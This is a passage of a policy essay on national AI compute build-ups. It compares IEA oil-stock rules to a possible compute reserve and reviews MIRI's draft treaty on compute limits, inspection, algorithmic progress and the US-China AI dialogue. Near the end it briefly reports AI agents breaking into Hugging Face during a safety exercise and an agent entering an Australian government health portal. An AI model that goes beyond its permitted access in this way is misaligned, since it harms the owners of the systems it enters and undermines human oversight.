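Official plans are weak evidence of motive, because ministers seeking money from a finance ministry and companies seeking subsidies or faster permits both have good reason to mention a foreign rival. A better test would compare how much each government spends after its rival announces a build-up with how much it would have spent anyway, which would estimate the reaction coefficient *a* in Richardson's arms race model. That is difficult because there are only a few years of data, and ChatGPT's success and rising chip supply affected every country at once during that period.

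Outside the United States and China, the fear of losing access to foreign providers, which CNAS sees as a cause of the rise in home-trained models, seems to matter more than another state's build-up. That fear comes from the supplier's power to cut a country off, and it would remain even if the supplier never built another data centre. For Malaysia or Brazil, a new American licence rule is therefore probably a stronger reason to build than a new cluster in Texas.

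## What national build-ups do to international coordination

Governments that fear being cut off from compute have made no promise to one another comparable to the one oil importers made in the 1970s. In 1973, Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and several other supporters of Israel. Sixteen importing countries responded the next year by founding the International Energy Agency, whose members, now 32, promise to store oil and help one another in an emergency.

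### The 90-day rule

Every IEA member that is a net oil importer must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. The agency uses the country's average daily net imports from the previous year and assumes that a tenth of the stored oil cannot be used, for instance because it is at the bottom of tanks. A country with net imports of a million barrels a day therefore needs about 100 million barrels in storage.

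Governments can hold emergency oil stocks themselves, set up an agency to hold them, or require oil companies to do so. Some of the stocks can be in another country if the two governments sign an agreement guaranteeing access in a crisis. A company that is short of oil can also buy a "ticket", which means paying another company to reserve oil that the buyer may purchase in an emergency. The seller can't count the same oil towards its own obligation. Other members review each country's system every five years.

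The current version of the founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), also has rules for sharing oil. If the group loses 7% of its normal supply, every member must cut its consumption by 7%, and the members divide the remaining oil by a formula. At a loss of 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. If only one country loses supply, it bears the first 7% itself and the others make up the rest, so a country that lost 20% would receive 13%. Once the agency's staff find that a loss is large enough, the emergency measures take effect within about three weeks unless a special majority of members votes to stop or delay them. A government that opposes sharing therefore has to persuade other members to vote with it.

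In the agency's six joint oil releases, members have used a simpler procedure, agreeing on a total and dividing it in proportion to their oil consumption. In March 2026, after Iran attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, the most ever. The IEA (2026) later put their contributions at 426 million, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan. Canada and Mexico, which have no duty to hold stocks, promised to pump more oil. Pakistan Today's *32 nations agree to release record 400 million barrels of oil* (2026) reports that the release would replace only about 20 days of lost supply and that oil prices still rose by nearly 5% that day. The reserve gave governments some time, but the IEA said that getting ships back through the strait mattered more.

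### What a rule for compute could borrow

A reserve rule for compute couldn't use days as its unit, because nobody can store chip-hours. A 90-day oil stock runs out after 90 days, whereas a reserve of chips supplies the same amount every day until the chips fail. It would make more sense to set the reserve as a share of the compute that a country rents abroad. A country that rents 200,000 H100-equivalents from foreign data centres and wants to keep a tenth of that work running through any cut-off would need the right to redirect 20,000 chips at home. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 each, those chips would cost $520 million and lose about $170 million of replacement value in the first year. A medium-sized country could afford that, especially since the chips can do other work in normal times.

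The IEA's oil ticket system would work well for AI compute, because a ticket is very similar to a contract for priority access to a data centre. The ban on counting oil twice would stop a cloud company from promising the same chips to two governments. The requirement for an agreement between governments would make a contract for chips abroad more reliable, though the host country could still break it.

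Governments could also copy the IEA's plans for cutting demand in an emergency. Drivers have to give up journeys to save petrol, but AI developers can postpone training runs and research. That could free many chips for hospitals or power grids without anyone keeping chips idle.

The reporting system is probably the easiest part to adopt. Under the treaty, governments must collect information about stocks, production, investment and prices from the oil companies in their territory and pass it to the agency. The agency keeps it confidential, and companies don't have to disclose customer lists or manufacturing secrets. A similar system for chips would replace the outside estimates that governments rely on now. Countries could join it without agreeing to any limit.

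The rest of the IEA's design is harder to copy for two reasons. The IEA mainly protects its members against outsiders, whereas the US government is most able to cut off a country's compute. American companies also own most of the world's AI compute, so a club without the United States would have little to share. A club that included it could help if a war over Taiwan stopped chip deliveries, but not in a dispute with Washington.

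The IEA also sets a minimum for members' oil stocks but no maximum. That works because one member's stocks do not threaten another, and every importer benefits when others can release oil. A rival's chips are more worrying, so a minimum for compute among allies could speed up the kind of build-up that race models describe.

### How build-ups make agreement harder

A government that has already bought chips loses money if an agreement makes it switch them off. This obstacle fades because chips lose most of their value within three years. An agreement that limits new purchases but lets existing chips keep running would therefore meet much less resistance. Power plants and buildings last longer, but most have other uses.

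Governments also own parts of the companies they would have to restrain. A limit on chip production could reduce the value of the US government's stake in Intel, though the government earns far more from taxing technology companies. The conflict of interest is greater in the UAE, where the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chairs the investment fund MGX. He would probably advise his brother, the president, on any agreement to slow AI development, and MGX could lose heavily if the president signed it.

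Each new national programme adds a party to any negotiation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped developing AI alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, it estimates that another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. New national programmes with enough chips and engineers could shorten those couple of years.

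Most of the 67 countries with sovereign AI projects are too small to matter for international coordination. A group of the ten largest spenders plus the United States and China would have 66 pairs of governments that need to trust each other, compared with 2,346 pairs among all 69 countries. Negotiations among 12 governments are difficult but not unusual.

### How build-ups could help

Large data centres are easy to find. Scher and colleagues expect that nobody could hide a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 would be difficult to detect. Most of the projects Leicht examined in mid-sized powers would be too large to hide. Public projects also produce budgets, planning applications and requests for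 grid connections that outsiders can check.

A government can make its chips harder to count. Emirati officials have considered dispersed sites and mountain vaults as protection from drones, and these would also make inspection harder. Even with an accurate count, inspectors would not know what the chips were being used for.

A country with a lot of compute may also gain a place in international negotiations, because others would need its consent. This gives middle powers some influence over an agreement that the United States and China might otherwise write alone. It also gives them a reason to build up more compute before the talks begin, especially if they expect quotas based on existing capacity. The naval treaty that five powers signed in Washington in 1922 set limits on battleships that roughly followed the sizes of their existing fleets.

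Some countries have influence without owning much compute. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a few Taiwanese factories make most AI chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could therefore help enforce a limit on new chips anywhere. A country whose data centres depend on Nvidia is in a weaker position because the US government can already restrict its next delivery.

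### Proposals to limit compute

Proposals to limit compute have usually taken nuclear treaties as their model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Companies that operate AI chips would report their computation to the new agency, and members would restrict exports of the best hardware to countries that did not join.

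A much more detailed draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. The draft limits the computation developers may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that can have fractional parts.

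| Training run | Rule | What it takes to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | 16 H100s running for a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 16 H100s running for two years |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Isambard-AI running for two days |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10^23 FLOP | Banned | 16 H100s running for ten weeks |

The times assume that the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed. If OpenAI could have used all the compute it had at the end of 2025 for one job, it would have reached the ban's threshold in ten minutes.

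The draft would therefore stop many national programmes as well as the leading companies. Even if the chips that trained South Korea's A.X K1 averaged only a quarter of their peak 16-bit speed, the run used about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used 3 × 10^24. They set the limit below the training compute of recent models to leave a margin for better training methods.

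Governments could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Exceptions would cover things like medical technology and self-driving cars. By Leicht's thresholds, a country could still run all its own inference but could no longer hope to compete at the frontier.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and register the location, type and number of chips. It would have to update the register every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days in advance. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so even the smallest data-centre projects that CNAS counts, at $2 million, would probably have to register. By comparison, the US limit on renting compute to Chinese companies starts at 758 H100s.

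Inspectors would check how countries use the registered chips. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference. Anyone who wanted to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show inspectors the code and data, use approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

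Countries that break the rules could face diplomatic pressure and then economic sanctions. If those failed, other countries could disrupt the work, for instance by disabling the data centre. Members would normally not sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. The governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. This measure comes closest to limiting accumulation, though it would allow enough production to replace old chips and some modest growth.

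The draft's inspection rules have a serious gap. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so China could veto an inspection if American officials suspected it of hiding a data centre. Refusing would look suspicious, and each country would keep using its own satellites and spies, but inspectors would have no right to enter either country against its wishes. Other countries, such as South Korea and Britain, would also have reason to hesitate. They would gain more secure access to chips, but they would give up large training runs under an agreement that Washington and Beijing control.

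Two 2026 papers examine how a government could check such limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews several proposals, including a "pause button" for the world's compute, and finds that all of them depend on technology that is not yet reliable enough. That technology includes meters inside chips and ways to prove what a developer trained without revealing the developer's secrets. Scher and colleagues allow for this by relying on inspectors at first. They think secure monitoring inside chips would take two to five years to develop, and longer to install.

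MIRI's follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), covers research that could undermine a limit on compute. This includes work that makes AI more capable and work that would make the agreement harder to enforce, such as methods for training one model across many scattered chips. The paper does not specify exactly which research governments should ban.

### Better algorithms and copied weights

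A fixed limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. After t years at that rate, a developer needs only 10^24/3^t FLOP to match a model that took 10^24 when the limit began. The table shows this amount and the number of H100s that could do the work in two years. The last column also assumes that chips keep improving at Epoch AI's average rate.

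| Years after the limit begins | FLOP needed | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 | $500,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 | $112,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 | $25,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 | $5,600 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 | $280 |

After a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could produce a model as capable as those the agreement banned at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

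The usual response to better algorithms is to lower the compute limit. Aguirre's proposed agency could lower it whenever algorithms improved. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, but keeping them lower after that would require the council's agreement. This works for a few years, but the limit would eventually have to cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

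Scher and colleagues propose banning research that improves algorithms, because better algorithms would weaken a limit on compute over time. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred are essential to the leading models. Inspectors could interview these people, keep track of their jobs and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The limit on compute would also slow the research, since researchers with fewer chips could run fewer experiments. But Scher and colleagues admit that small groups can develop new methods on common hardware. The limit could therefore work for several years without a research ban, but it could last for decades only if the ban worked too.

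Governments also cannot recover every copy of a model whose weights have been released. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them open-weight. The draft only restricts further training of these models. If developers released a very dangerous model before the agreement took effect, governments would have to control inference too, which would be far more intrusive.

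Scher and colleagues reply that governments should stop before anyone trains such a model. That is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't address the dangerous abilities open-weight models already have. The draft aims to prevent superintelligence, so a government mainly worried about cyberattacks would gain less from it.

### Partial arrangements

Existing agreements on compute are much less ambitious. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the European Union and more than 30 countries, comes closest to sharing a national resource. Its members pay for supercomputers together and divide the time on them. EuroHPC allocates half of the time on LUMI, a large machine in Finland, to researchers across Europe, and the countries that paid for the machine divide the other half in proportion to their contributions. Members have to pay their share and let foreigners use the computers,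 but they can still build as many machines of their own as they like.

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing supplies for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its early signatories included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and the UAE, Qatar and India joined in early 2026. They agreed to cooperate and reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, which in practice mostly means China. The declaration is not legally binding and has no rule on stockpiles or formula for sharing chips in a shortage. It also does not guarantee access to American technology. Eleven months after Singapore signed, BIS added it to the countries that need licences for advanced chips.

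A digital embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that a state uses in another country under its own law. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg, and under a 2017 agreement Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies run data centres there under foreign law. A country with little electricity could use such an arrangement to keep AI chips abroad while protecting its data from the host's courts and police.

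A digital embassy agreement binds only the host and the guest. An embassy with Nvidia chips would still need American permission to get more of them, and its legal status wouldn't protect it from a drone strike. The host would also control its electricity supply. For a country that wants a reserve of compute, a digital embassy is like the oil stocks an IEA member holds abroad, and depends just as much on the host government keeping its word.

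The United Nations has the widest membership but the weakest commitments. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue excludes military uses and ends with a summary by its chairs rather than a treaty. It gives countries without much compute a voice, but the American government rejects central control of AI by international bodies. Other rules, such as the OECD's limits on cheap export credit and the Santiago Principles for sovereign wealth funds, cover only parts of the build-up.

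### The United States, China and calls to slow down

In September 2026, some AI companies began asking for restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the 12th. According to the news agency ANI, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the idea of pacing and made the same promise. Elon Musk also supported Amodei.

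Admitting evaluators is a real commitment, but it doesn't limit how many chips a company may buy. Companies would also find it hard to slow down together without government help, because competition law restricts how far rivals can agree to limit what they produce.

Before his late-September summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump opposed new rules that could delay AI development, although he said the authorities could step in when necessary, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). He also does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chinese officials have stressed the need for human control of advanced systems, but China also plans to multiply its computing capacity.

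The two governments still set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits at the summit, and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue". The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what the two sides would tell each other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

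Recent accidents prompted the idea of a warning channel. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal. If an American agent entered a Chinese hospital's systems, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack.

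Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm.

By mid-November, Washington and Beijing were still developing the channel. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). None of the topics he listed concerned how many chips either country holds. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, thinks the summit's limited results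 may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, neither side has much reason to accept limits, because the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

Governments would have to concede less to register their largest data centres than to accept a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin by declaring sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and add smaller ones later. American and Chinese intelligence services can probably see most of the largest sites already, so declaring them would reveal few secrets. Each government could check the other's list against its own satellite images and learn whether the other reports honestly before either had to give up any chips.
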